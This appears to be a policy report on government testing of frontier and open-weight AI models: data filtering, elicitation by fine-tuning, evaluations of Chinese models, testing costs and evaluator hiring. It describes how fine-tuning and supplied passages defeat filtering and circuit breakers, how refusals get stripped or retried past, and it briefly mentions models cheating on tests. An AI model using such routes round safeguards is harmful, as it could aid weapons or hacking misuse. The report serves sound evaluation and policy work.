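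The researchers measured the models' knowledge with a multiple-choice test on biology relevant to weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, against 25% for random guessing, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that did not show the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and filtering did not reduce their general knowledge.

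The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps. The models remained substantially resistant, whereas earlier protections had typically failed within a few hundred steps. The attack was large by academic standards, but it took only about 17 hours on two H200 GPUs, which a professional opportunist could afford. The study doesn't show what a state could do with a year and better data.

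Filtering also failed when the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. The filtered models could use it about as well as an unfiltered one. Circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics, prevented this, but fine-tuning quickly undid it. No combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied passages. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can already find the right passages may not gain much from the model, but this is less reassuring when an agent can find and combine hundreds of passages.

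Other evidence on filtering is mixed. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a test at Anthropic in which filtering reduced accuracy on harmful questions by 33%, measured relative to random guessing, and preserved useful abilities. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of some biology data used to train gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect when they compared it with a similar model trained without that reduction. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Siegel and Henderson) explains that developers also filter data for models that learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of text, such as Evo 2. In October 2026 AISI reported that filtering in open-weight protein models was effective and selective but might not withstand fine-tuning.

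Filtering looks less promising against hacking, because the skills overlap so much with ordinary programming. In biology it seems worth doing, but it makes the evaluator's job harder. A filtered model may do badly on every standard test but much better after an attacker supplies the missing material. To test for this, the evaluator has to supply that material too, which is another reason for evaluators to have access to hazardous data.

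### Government tests of Chinese models

By August 2026 the US centre had published five evaluations of Chinese open-weight models, the last of them with UK AISI.

| Model | Published | Elicitation reported | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | 30 September 2025 | 19 benchmarks, with a common jailbreak in the safeguard tests | The best US model solved over 20% more hacking and software tasks |
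| Kimi K2 Thinking | 12 December 2025 | Eight capability benchmarks | 40% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, against 74% for GPT-5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 May 2026 | A simple agent with 1 million "weighted" tokens per hacking exercise | About 8 months behind leading US models overall |
| GLM-5.2 | 17 July 2026 | The same, and up to 300 messages for each exploit | Level with GPT-5.2 overall and Claude Opus 4.6 in hacking |
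| Kimi K3 | 23 July 2026 | Ten attempts at The Last Ones with 100 million tokens each, and 41 exploit tasks | Finished the simulated attack once |

The weighted count includes output tokens in full, new input tokens at 23% and total input tokens at 2%. An agent rereads its history at every step, so total input grows quickly. A run with 400,000 output tokens, 400,000 new input tokens and 25 million total input tokens would come to just under 1 million. These budgets are therefore larger than they look, but they can't be compared directly with UK AISI's.

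CAISI reported no fine-tuning in any of these evaluations. It said it had not tested a version of GLM-5.2 with the refusals removed, but noted that anyone running the model could remove them. AISI did no model-specific elicitation when it tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and it expected that this had slightly lowered the results. The two institutes have therefore reported little use of the main advantage that open weights give them.

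The skill to modify models may not matter much for hacking. GLM-5.2 never refused in ten exploit tasks that CAISI used to test its safeguards, and UK AISI got past DeepSeek V4 Pro's occasional refusals by retrying. Fine-tuning had also added little to gpt-oss's hacking ability. The token budget is a greater concern, because recent models got much further in UK AISI's tests when given larger budgets.

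The omission matters more in biology, where much of the gain in OpenAI's study came from ending refusals. CAISI measured how often GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were right. Its published results therefore provide very little evidence of how much a modified Chinese model could help someone trying to make a biological weapon. Classified tests may have covered this.

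Independent testing is still much better than relying on the developer's own results. DeepSeek's figures put V4 Pro about two months behind the leading US models. CAISI put it eight months behind, and some of its tests were ones DeepSeek could not have seen.

A government may also have an interest in the result. CAISI's announcement of its first DeepSeek evaluation quoted the commerce secretary saying that "American AI dominates". An agency that hopes to show a national lead has little reason to work hard to elicit the full capabilities of a foreign model. CAISI's methods offer some protection against this bias, since it chose its benchmarks for V4 Pro before seeing the results and used the settings that DeepSeek recommended. It also kept publishing after June, when Senator Ted Budd (2026) objected to reports that officials had told it to stop.

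### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The most recent government estimate of the gap in months is from UK AISI, which found in July 2026 that leading open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months.

The shorter figure comes from 70 separate hacking tasks, on which GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The longer one comes from the simulated networks, where GLM-5.2 got about as far on The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. UK AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because there are fewer networks than tasks, and because a model with enough hacking skill may still stall if it can't sustain a long plan.

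Kimi K3 appeared too late for that estimate. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps on The Last Ones, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. Opus 4.6 had averaged 16, which would put K3 roughly five months behind. But later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. K3 also did not gain full control of the target in any of 41 exploit tasks, while the leading models did so in an average of 20.

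These estimates compare released models, so they leave out models that companies keep for internal use. They also change whenever a developer releases a new open-weight or closed model. UK AISI warns that the narrower gap does not predict whether open-weight models will soon match the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

The institute describes the gap as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. The full 76-day programme described earlier for testing a closed model would take more than half of the four-month gap.

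### The US decision to leave open-weight models out

On 4 August 2026 the White House showed AI companies its voluntary framework for testing models before release. The framework defined a covered model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, according to Axios, and stated that nothing in it should restrict open models after release. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) described the exemption as applying to models made by US companies. Chinese developers were unlikely to volunteer for testing anyway.

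The exemption may have been temporary. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials told companies at the same meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models. Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that the White House planned to include these models once they reached the frontier. Because the framework is secret, outsiders can't check whether the plan has gone ahead.

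The exemption has reasonable arguments behind it. The government can test an open-weight model after release without asking anyone. If the model is months behind closed models, testers will already have seen similar abilities in those. A review would also delay US developers while Chinese competitors released stronger models without one. Many businesses want open-weight models because they are cheaper and easier to control. In December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to them, citing lower costs across industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

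A test is most useful while someone can still act on the result. After a bad result, the developer of a closed model can strengthen its safeguards or withdraw it even if it has already been released, while the developer of an open-weight model can do so only before release. The case for pre-release review is therefore stronger for open-weight models.

Waiting until open-weight models reach the frontier would fix only part of this problem. As the closed frontier advances, a model six months behind it can still be dangerous. Kimi K3 was well behind the leading models when it finished a simulated attack that no model had completed before Claude Mythos Preview did. A threshold based on a model's capabilities rather than its rank would fit the risk better. The government could then ask a US developer for worst-case fine-tuning of the kind OpenAI has already done, without requesting it for less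 capable models.

### Testing a foreign model within days of release

US rules on testing before release will not apply to the strongest open-weight models as long as they are Chinese. For those models, a government's ability to test quickly after release matters most.

Published evaluations show that governments are getting faster. CAISI published its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking 36 days after the model's release. Its GLM-5.2 assessment is dated 22 days after that model's release, and NIST posted it 9 days later. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 took seven days and came out before the weights. Moonshot had opened its service on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July. The two institutes could run only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted.

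Eleven days' notice is useful, but testing a model through a foreign company's service may reveal the test tasks to that company. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers rather than through Z.ai's service. An agency with secret tasks would probably also have to wait for the weights.

Downloading K3's 1.56 terabytes would take about 21 minutes at 10 gigabits per second. A team with chips already reserved might need a few days to get a model of a new design running correctly and reproduce some of the developer's scores. Ten attempts at The Last Ones, run in parallel with 100 million tokens each, would then take little more than a day at the speed assumed in the 30-day plan for a closed model. A state that has its tasks, scaffolds and servers ready could therefore measure a foreign model's hacking ability within about a week of getting the weights.

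Worst-case fine-tuning would take longer, probably weeks. The team would have to adapt its training software to the new model, run the training several times and have specialists judge the results. It can prepare by clearing staff to handle hazardous data and by practising on the developer's previous model, since companies such as Z.ai and Moonshot release new versions regularly. Attackers face the same delay, and most will be less prepared than a good government team. After a week, the team could use a first result to warn defenders which kinds of attack to expect, while the fine-tuning continued.

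## What elicitation costs in computing power and money

A government can test a foreign model within a week of its release only if it has already paid for the servers, tasks and staff. A full test campaign also needs inference, fine-tuning and, for some models, a secure place to run them. Inference is the easiest of these costs to estimate:

cost = tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × price per token

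Suppose an institute runs 500 tasks with ten attempts at each, and every attempt uses 10 million tokens at an average price of $5 per million. The 5,000 attempts use 50 billion tokens and cost $250,000. With 100 million tokens per attempt, the limit UK AISI set on The Last Ones, the cost rises to $2.5 million. Testing 20 models a year at that higher limit would cost $50 million. The US centre tested models at roughly that rate up to May 2026, though most of its evaluations were probably much smaller.

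### Checking the price

Developers charge different prices for different kinds of token. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for the company's strongest generally available model. A cache read, which reuses text the service stored at an earlier step, costs $0.20 per million tokens. This lower price matters a great deal for agents, which reread their history at every step. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that the firm, which tests models independently, used 28.3 billion input tokens and 275 million output tokens to run its nine benchmarks, so output made up less than 1% of the total.

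With that mix, Fable 5.2 costs an average of $8.31 per million tokens without caching. If 95% of the input comes from the cache, the average falls to about $1.07, even though storing new text costs $10 per million tokens, according to Franzen (2026) in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. The assumed $5 is correct only if a little over half of the input comes from the cache.

UK AISI's spending suggests that the lower figure is closer to normal practice. In hacking tests with a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and less than $60 for the most expensive run. Any run that used all 50 million tokens therefore cost less than $1.20 per million. The tests used models from 2025 and earlier, but the result agrees well with the estimate for Fable 5.2.

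Testing 20 models with 100 million tokens per attempt costs $10 million at $1 per million tokens, compared with $50 million at $5. Even the $10 million estimate is probably too high, because many attempts end in success or failure before they reach the token limit. But an institute could lose the cache discount if its scaffold keeps rewriting the model's history, or if a developer hosts an unreleased model on a makeshift service. It is therefore reasonable to assume $5 in a cautious budget, though that price would give a poor forecast of actual spending.

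### Checking the token budgets

Rising token budgets reduce the savings from lower prices. At $1 per million tokens, raising the budget from 100 million to 500 million tokens per attempt would bring the cost back to $50 million. AISI notes that a recent model used up to 1 billion tokens on MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, and estimates that a week-long task for a person needs billions.

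No institute needs to spend that much on every task. Suppose it allows 10 million tokens per attempt on 450 of its 500 tasks, 100 million on 40 harder ones, and 1 billion on the ten longest. Ten attempts at each task would use 185 billion tokens and cost $185,000 at $1 per million tokens, or $925,000 at $5. The ten longest tasks would use more than half of the tokens. Time may be a tighter limit than money, since a billion-token attempt takes almost 12 days at 1,000 tokens per second.

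Paying more also doesn't guarantee a better result. Franzen reports that Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 per task on a coding benchmark at its "High" effort setting and $44.70 at "Max", but scored lower at "Max" than at the setting just below it. A tester who chose the most expensive setting would have underestimated what the model could do.

A low price per token can also be misleading. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) gave models three attempts at each of 39 hacking exercises, with spending limits of up to $2.10 per attempt. Most full runs cost between $30 and $95. DeepSeek V4 Flash cost about a sixth as much per tool call as GPT-5.5 but made seven times as many calls, so its run cost $48.88 against $42.47 for GPT-5.5. It also solved fewer exercises. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts, so its run cost $1.64 but did not measure its hacking ability.

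### Finding the best set-up and checking the answers

The illustration covers only the final test, but comparing prompts, scaffolds and settings beforehand also uses tokens. According to *EarlyEval* (2026), a single run of one agent through a software benchmark costs from several hundred dollars to more than $2,200, and a development cycle may need dozens of such runs.

Successive halving can save money. The team tries every set-up on a few tasks, drops the worst half, and repeats this with more tasks until one or two remain. In *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026), this method met the researchers' target for choosing a good agent on one software benchmark at 6.6% of the cost of testing every agent in full. The saving may be smaller in capability testing. A set-up designed for very long attempts could look mediocre on the short tasks in the first round, and the team would drop it.

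*EarlyEval* uses a small statistical model to predict whether an attempt will succeed and stops the attempt once confidence in the prediction is high enough. This suits routine benchmarks but is risky for elicitation, because a predictor trained on ordinary attempts might stop the long runs that solve the hardest tasks late. An institute could use early stopping to choose between scaffolds and turn it off for the final test.

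Checking answers adds to the cost of a test when no program can do it. *LongSearchEval* (2026), a benchmark of long web searches, uses other AI models to verify sources and judge the results. This checking accounts for 38% of the benchmark's $2,943 budget, which covers about 3.3 billion tokens. Biology tests may also need AI models to check answers, with human specialists reviewing at least a sample of the judgements.

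### The cost of a whole campaign

The table below adds the other parts of a campaign for one model. Most of the inputs are assumptions, chosen to show which costs matter.

| Part | Assumptions | Cost per model |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | 500 tasks, ten attempts each, 100 million tokens per attempt, at $1–5 per million | $0.5–2.5 million |
| Fine-tuning | 320 high-end chips for two weeks, at $4.50 per chip-hour | $0.5 million |
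| Expert time | Ten people for 76 days, at $350,000 a year each including overheads | $0.7 million |
| Task building | Two weeks of expert time per task, with the cost spread over 20 models | $0.3 million |
| Secure hosting | $155–275 million to set up, spread over 100 models in five years | $1.6–2.8 million |
| **Total** | | **$3.6–6.8 million** |

Training every weight of Kimi K3 would require roughly the 320 chips assumed here, and the hourly price comes from the experiment in which eight hours on one chip cost less than $36. Two weeks would allow some supervised fine-tuning. Worst-case reinforcement learning could cost far more, since OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss assumed an attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing.

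Building all 500 tasks takes about $6.7 million of expert time, but the cost per test is low because the tasks are reused across many tests. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expects that test suites can run for many years before they need major updates. AISI's experience suggests that hacking tasks become outdated sooner, since some of the latest models had reached the limits of its short ones by May 2026. If a set of tasks lasted for only five models, building it would cost $1.3 million per model, which could be more than the cost of inference.

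Secure hosting is the most uncertain cost. The set-up figure, from the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, covers a whole new centre, not only the computers. An institute that tests closed models through the developer's service doesn't need one. Without the facility, the campaign costs $2–4 million per model, or $40–80 million a year for 20 models.

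### What governments spend and what analysts recommend

The budgets quoted for the US centre differ mainly in whether they include a federal loan. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, gives the same figure and puts it at about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget. The Institute for Progress counts $15 million for the same year because it adds half of the $10 million loan that the centre received from a federal technology fund for fiscal 2025 and 2026 combined.

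| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Up to $10 million | US centre's appropriation for fiscal 2026 |
| About $15 million | The appropriation plus half of the two-year loan |
| $20 million a year | Level that a House bill would authorise for fiscal 2027–2032 |
| $27 million | President's request for fiscal 2027 |
| $26 million a year | Institute for Progress estimate for a limited centre |
| $84 million a year | Institute for Progress estimate for an equipped centre |
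| $67–155 million a year, plus $155–275 million to set up | Federation of American Scientists proposal |
| About $80 million a year | UK AISI, as implied by the Associated Press comparison |

The limited centre would run basic evaluations and set baseline standards. The equipped centre would carry out every task the administration's AI Action Plan gives it, including work on international standards and monitoring of foreign AI. The Federation of American Scientists wants a larger body, with 80–150 technical staff, its own secure computers, a research programme and a role in warning the president about AI emergencies. Neither organisation estimates the cost of elicitation alone.

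In June 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored the House bill, called its $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it. He said it was not yet possible to know how much the centre needed. That is fair, but Congress could learn more by asking the centre to report the tokens, staff time and money it uses in each evaluation.

With $10 million a year, the US centre could afford at most a few campaigns like the one above, even if it did nothing else. The UK figure is close to the Institute for Progress estimate for an equipped centre. The institute also calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain as a share of total government spending. That figure is a weak guide to need, because testing a model costs about the same whatever the size of the country.

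### How much of the budget should go on computing

The Institute for Progress sets computing at 8% of personnel and overhead costs, and contracts and grants at 10%. If the $84 million total covers only those two items plus personnel and overhead, computing gets about $5.7 million (84 ÷ 1.18 × 0.08). Inference and fine-tuning in the illustrated campaign cost $1 million to $3 million per model, so the computing budget would pay for about six models at the lower token price or two at the higher one.

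The 8% could still be enough for a centre that runs smaller tests or gets free computing from developers. With 10 million tokens per attempt at $1 per million, inference costs only $50,000 per model. But the Institute for Progress also wants the centre to experiment with scaffolds until it finds the most effective ones. A centre that did this with long runs and its own fine-tuning would need several times the 8%. Computing for 20 full campaigns a year would cost $20–60 million.

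Press reporting in September 2026 suggested that the NSA was spending billions of dollars on testing AI models, a different scale of spending, with computing power as the largest item. This is weak evidence for setting a budget because the NSA's spending is classified, and outsiders can't check the amount or what the agency counts as testing. An August story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) offers partial support. It reported that agencies including the Defense Department, the CIA and the NSA had already spent billions on AI. But that total included weapons that need less human control, as well as tests of whether AI systems could break into military networks or crack nuclear codes.

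Routine testing of models is unlikely to explain such a sum. A billion dollars would pay for the inference in 400 campaigns at $2.5 million each, far more campaigns than there are frontier models. Some of the money may have been spent on data centres that the agencies also use for intelligence work, or on tests that used models for purposes other than evaluating them. The August story describes testing whether Claude Mythos could break into highly protected foreign networks, which elicits the model's capabilities but also prepares for an operation.

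A third possibility is that the NSA pushes some models much further than civilian testers do. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the agency scrutinises unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows. He also reports that at least three leading companies told the government they could plausibly break encryption with enough computing power. A serious attempt to measure that ability could cost almost any amount. This is a reason to budget separately for a few very expensive questions, but it doesn't mean that every evaluation needs billions.

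### Public and classified computers

UK AISI began with more money than its American counterpart. The Federation of American Scientists puts its initial funding at £100 million (about $125 million at the time), which may not have been an annual budget. According to AI Tech Connect, a website with no named author, the institute relied for most of its first two years on developers' services and a small cluster of its own. It then moved much of its research to Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer at the University of Bristol that began operating in June 2025.

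A public supercomputer is well suited to running and fine-tuning open-weight models, because the weights are not secret. A developer would be much less willing to put the weights of an unreleased closed model on a machine that university researchers also use.

The Federation of American Scientists recommends running tests that involve closed weights and secret data on a cluster of 128 to 512 high-end chips, cut off from outside networks. Meta used far more chips, 16,000, to train Llama 3.1, but even the smallest version of the cluster could run a model the size of Kimi K3, and the largest could fine-tune all of its weights. The security would be much harder to provide than the chips. The proposal calls for RAND's Security Level 5, which is meant to withstand the most capable states. It cites a warning that no existing data centre or AI laboratory was secure enough to stop such states from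 stealing a model. Any price estimate is speculative because nobody yet knows how to build such a facility. Less sensitive tests could run at the Energy Department's national laboratories, which already have large computers.

US intelligence agencies have had trouble getting ordinary modern chips onto their classified networks. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a New York Times story from May, reports that a shortage of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips had made it harder for the CIA and NSA to test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT. The White House had approved a secret $9 billion request, which Congress still had to fund, and was redirecting $800 million to get some computing power sooner. The story relies on unnamed current and former officials. A White House spokesman dismissed such accounts as selectively sourced but did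 not deny the shortage.

Money alone could not end the shortage quickly. Classified data centres are physically separate from commercial ones, and the new chips need liquid cooling and very large amounts of electricity. The agencies could do some work on unclassified networks, but that might expose secrets. Anthropic's Mythos could run on older chips, which helps explain why the White House let the NSA keep using it despite the Pentagon's dispute with the company.

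Access to models depends partly on computing supply. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models. Executive Gov notes that the agency could use a service the company hosts or run the model in an environment the government controls. The developer supplies the chips for a hosted service, but to run models itself, the government needs enough classified computing for every model it wants to test, and possibly for several at once.

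### Who pays

Taxpayers already pay for most government testing, and the US administration could increase the centre's budget without waiting for Congress. NIST receives about $1.1 billion a year for its laboratories, and the Institute for Progress estimates that NIST's leaders can redirect a large part of this. Other agencies could also pay the centre to evaluate models they plan to use, but the Institute considers such payments too small and irregular to support even a limited centre.

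Developers can give testers free use of their models and computers. This could remove most of the inference bill, but developers could still restrict the number or length of runs. A written agreement that guarantees a token budget, parallel runs and fine-tuning would reduce that problem. Tests with secret data would still need government computers.

Industry could also give money. A bill called the EPIC Act would create a foundation through which companies and philanthropies could support NIST's work, including hiring programmes and partnerships. The Institute for Progress still wants Congress to fund the centre's core work, which seems wise, because a centre that depended on donations from the companies it tests would have a reason to avoid upsetting them.

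Fees are more predictable than donations, and Congress has used them elsewhere in the Commerce Department. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), a draft bill for fiscal 2027, lets the department's trade agency keep $12 million in fees towards a budget of $590 million. The bill has to override a law that normally sends such receipts to the Treasury, so the AI centre would probably need similar permission to keep its fees.

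Dividing an $84 million budget among 20 models would mean a fee of $4.2 million per model. A leading developer could easily afford that, but a small company releasing an open-weight model might not. While testing remains voluntary, a fee would give companies a reason to decline it, and Chinese developers would have no reason to pay. Fees make more sense if testing becomes a legal condition of release, with the amount based on the developer's revenue and charged regardless of the result. Until then, the public has to pay for the staff, the tasks and the secure computers, while developers can reasonably supply the inference for tests of their own models.

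## Hiring people who can elicit frontier capabilities

Ten specialists working for 76 days account for only $0.7 million of the campaign costed above, but they may be the hardest part to obtain. An institute with money can buy tokens the same day but may wait most of a year for an engineer with the right security clearance. That engineer may already earn more than the law lets the government pay.

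### The jobs in an elicitation team

The AI Security Institute's job advertisement *Misuse Red Team*, which closed in September 2026, distinguishes two kinds of technical staff. Research scientists choose the questions and design the experiments, while research engineers build the software that runs them at scale. Some people do both. An elicitation team needs the same mix, spread over at least six specialisms. The last two columns of the table are judgements based on who else competes for each skill and how much the work depends on the model being tested.

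| Specialist | Work | Supply | Sharing or contracting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning engineer | Trains the model on scored attempts and keeps the training stable | Very scarce outside the developers | Difficult, though one small group could serve several agencies |
| Systems engineer | Runs very large models across many chips | Scarce for the largest models | Possible with national laboratories and cloud companies |
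| Agent builder | Writes scaffolds and tools, and reads failed runs | Many software engineers, few with current experience | Best kept in-house |
| Offensive-security specialist | Builds target networks and judges whether an exploit is real | Scarce, and well paid elsewhere | Possible with security firms and intelligence agencies |
| Biologist or chemist | Writes tasks and marks answers that no program can check | Many qualified, few cleared for weapons work | Easy to share between departments |
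| Statistician | Sets the number of attempts and estimates the uncertainty | The easiest to hire | Easy to share |

The Institute for Progress expects the US centre to develop its chemical, biological and nuclear tests with departments such as Energy and Homeland Security, which already employ the experts. It assigns few staff to general capability tests, because industry already does those well.

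Hacking tests need people who combine two fields. Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher*, an undated job advertisement for the British institute, called for skills such as network engineering or binary analysis (working out what a program does from its compiled form). It also listed experience building automated tools for simulated attacks, or measuring their effects, as an advantage. A more recent AI Security Institute advertisement describes the daily work as building simulated networks, testing models before release and checking odd results, such as a model cheating.

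A security firm can build a vulnerable network without knowing about the newest model. But if an institute also contracts out the scaffold and the training, it may have nobody who can tell whether the contractor stopped too early. Some outside testers also work for developers, as SecureBio did when OpenAI was preparing gpt-oss. A government therefore needs permanent staff, even if only a few, who can do the model-specific work themselves.

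### Knowledge that ages quickly

People learn much of this skill by doing the work and find it hard to write down. An engineer who has recently trained a large model may notice within hours that a faulty checker is rewarding the wrong behaviour. Someone who has read hundreds of failed runs learns to tell whether a model lacks an ability or has misread a tool's output. The Institute for Progress describes evaluators searching hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to find out whether it reached an answer by brute force or failed because the question was flawed.

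The evidence on how quickly this knowledge goes out of date is indirect. An engineer who left an AI developer in 2024 would have learned to prompt for step-by-step reasoning, build elaborate scaffolds and split a token budget into many short attempts. These techniques now tend to help less. A reasonable guess is that detailed knowledge of how to handle the latest models stays useful for about a year, while skill in designing experiments and finding faults stays useful for much longer.

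Evaluators can keep their knowledge current if they have regular access to new models. A team that gets each model only after its release, or can't fine-tune it, will fall behind the developer's own staff, no matter how skilled its members were when they joined.

### Pay

| Job or limit | Annual pay |
|---|---|
| Ceiling of the main US federal pay scale (grade GS-15, Washington, 2025) | $195,200 |
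| Usual US cap on salary, awards and bonuses together | $250,600 |
| Median software engineer at leading AI companies | Over $500,000 |
| UK AISI, lowest advertised level | £65,000–75,000 |
| UK AISI, middle level | £105,000–115,000 |
| UK AISI, highest advertised level | £145,000 |

The US and industry figures come from *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026), a brief for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Trump administration. Its industry figure comes from Levels.fyi, a site that collects pay reports, and probably includes company shares.

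The Institute for Progress uses the GS-15 ceiling as its average technical salary and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover benefits and other overheads, which gives about $350,000 per person. It accepts that this is too low for senior researchers, whom the centre would have to hire on special pay scales.

A $250,600 cap on total pay limits how much bonuses can help. A 25% bonus on a $195,200 salary brings the total to $244,000. With approval from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency, an employer can offer a 50% bonus, which would bring the total to $292,800 if there were no cap. OPM can lift the cap for jobs it designates as critical.

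UK AISI exceeds normal civil service pay by adding a "technical allowance" to a base salary. At the highest level, the allowance is £70,395 of the £145,000 total. The employer also pays 28.97% of the base salary into a pension, which is about £21,600 a year at that level. At an assumed $1.30 to the pound, £145,000 is about $189,000, so the two governments' normal ceilings are close. British pay varies between employers. In June 2026, the Alan Turing Institute, which houses part of a government programme on AI security, advertised for an offensive-security researcher at £45,505 to £51,465. That is less than UK AISI's lowest level, though the jobs may differ in seniority.

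Testing would still be affordable if specialists were paid more. If the ten specialists in the illustrated campaign each earned $500,000 and other overheads stayed the same, this would add about $0.6 million to the campaign's cost of $3.6–6.8 million. In the United States, the main obstacle is the legal limit on each person's pay. An evaluation team doesn't need the few people who attract the largest offers, such as the $1.5 billion package that Meta reportedly offered one recruit, which no government could match.

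### Rules that slow or exclude candidates

The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, studied how the US government could bring in AI experts during a crisis and found that even the faster hiring routes usually take three to six months. A Secret clearance typically takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most restricted intelligence can take six months to more than a year. By then, a recruit who has stopped working on new models may have lost much of the knowledge that made them worth hiring.

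Only US citizens can get these clearances, which excludes a significant share of the AI experts working in the US. Britain is more flexible about unclassified work. The AI Security Institute can hire almost all nationalities for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, according to its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. But the two lower levels of national security vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest usually requires ten. A newly arrived researcher can therefore start testing models but can't immediately join the most secret work.

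Standards on past drug use disqualify some candidates and discourage others from applying, particularly in places such as Silicon Valley. The Institute for Law & AI suggests asking about drug use over a shorter period, or granting waivers to people with critical expertise who pose little risk. Agencies could adopt either without changing who gets access to secrets afterwards.

Company shares are a harder problem, because staff at AI developers often hold shares or options whose value could change if a government test delayed a release. Federal rules may require a recruit to sell them, which is unattractive for someone joining for only a few months. Letting the recruit keep the shares and avoid testing that company would be a poor substitute, because a bad result for a competitor could make the shares more valuable. These rules and restrictions on later employment deter good candidates, but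 an evaluator with a financial stake in the result would undermine the purpose of a government test.

### What governments have tried

Britain's AISI is the best evidence that a government can hire people who can elicit frontier capabilities for less than industry pays. It has reported more than 100 technical staff and has drawn leaders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, had led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before taking his first government job (*Why I joined AISI*). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with bringing top technical talent into government despite lower salaries.

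The institute's job advertisements suggest that it competes for staff by offering access to several companies' unreleased models, ample computing power, freedom to publish and direct contact with the prime minister's office. A developer can match the computing power but can't offer early access to its rivals' models. If these are the reasons people join, cutting the institute's access to models or its freedom to publish would also make recruitment harder.

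Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as the US centre, although many observers think the US team includes some of the strongest technical people in Washington. One is Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning models at OpenAI. Transformer also notes that OpenAI's published report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had found and none that the US centre had found. This difference is weak evidence about the quality of either team, because UK AISI also has a much larger budget and some US findings may be secret.

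**Special hiring routes.** US agencies can already avoid some of the normal rules, but each route has a limit that matters for elicitation.

| Route | What it allows | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-hire authority | Skips most ranking and selection rules, for AI jobs through 2028 | Does not make the job better paid |
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Borrows staff from universities and non-profits and shares the cost | Excludes for-profit companies |
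| Expert or consultant appointment | Brings in people from companies | They can't do work that regular staff already do |
| Schedule A appointment | Allows a wider range of work | The employer and the government can't share the cost |
| Highly Qualified Experts | Pays a limited number of people outside the normal range | Pentagon only |

Mahmood concludes that direct hiring makes it easier to select candidates, but that attracting suitable ones remains the greater challenge. He proposes a civilian version of the Pentagon scheme that would let each agency hire up to 20 AI experts. Twenty people could be enough for a complete elicitation team, and the proposal is probably the most useful of these reforms because it addresses both pay and procedure.

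OPM announced the **US Tech Force** in December 2025 to place cohorts of 1,000 technologists in federal agencies for one or two years. It attracted more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, which shows that many technical people will consider government work. But these aren't applications from people who can train frontier models, and most agencies want help with adopting technology. Mahmood suggests that Congress give OPM $50 million to cover a third of the fellows' salaries. For a full cohort, that implies an average salary of about $150,000, well below even the GS-15 ceiling. The programme may be a good way to recruit software engineers and data analysts, but not reinforcement-learning specialists.

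Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House hearing in July 2026 that the US centre should recruit talented people for tours of duty, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He said testing experts were especially hard to recruit because they could easily earn more in the private sector.

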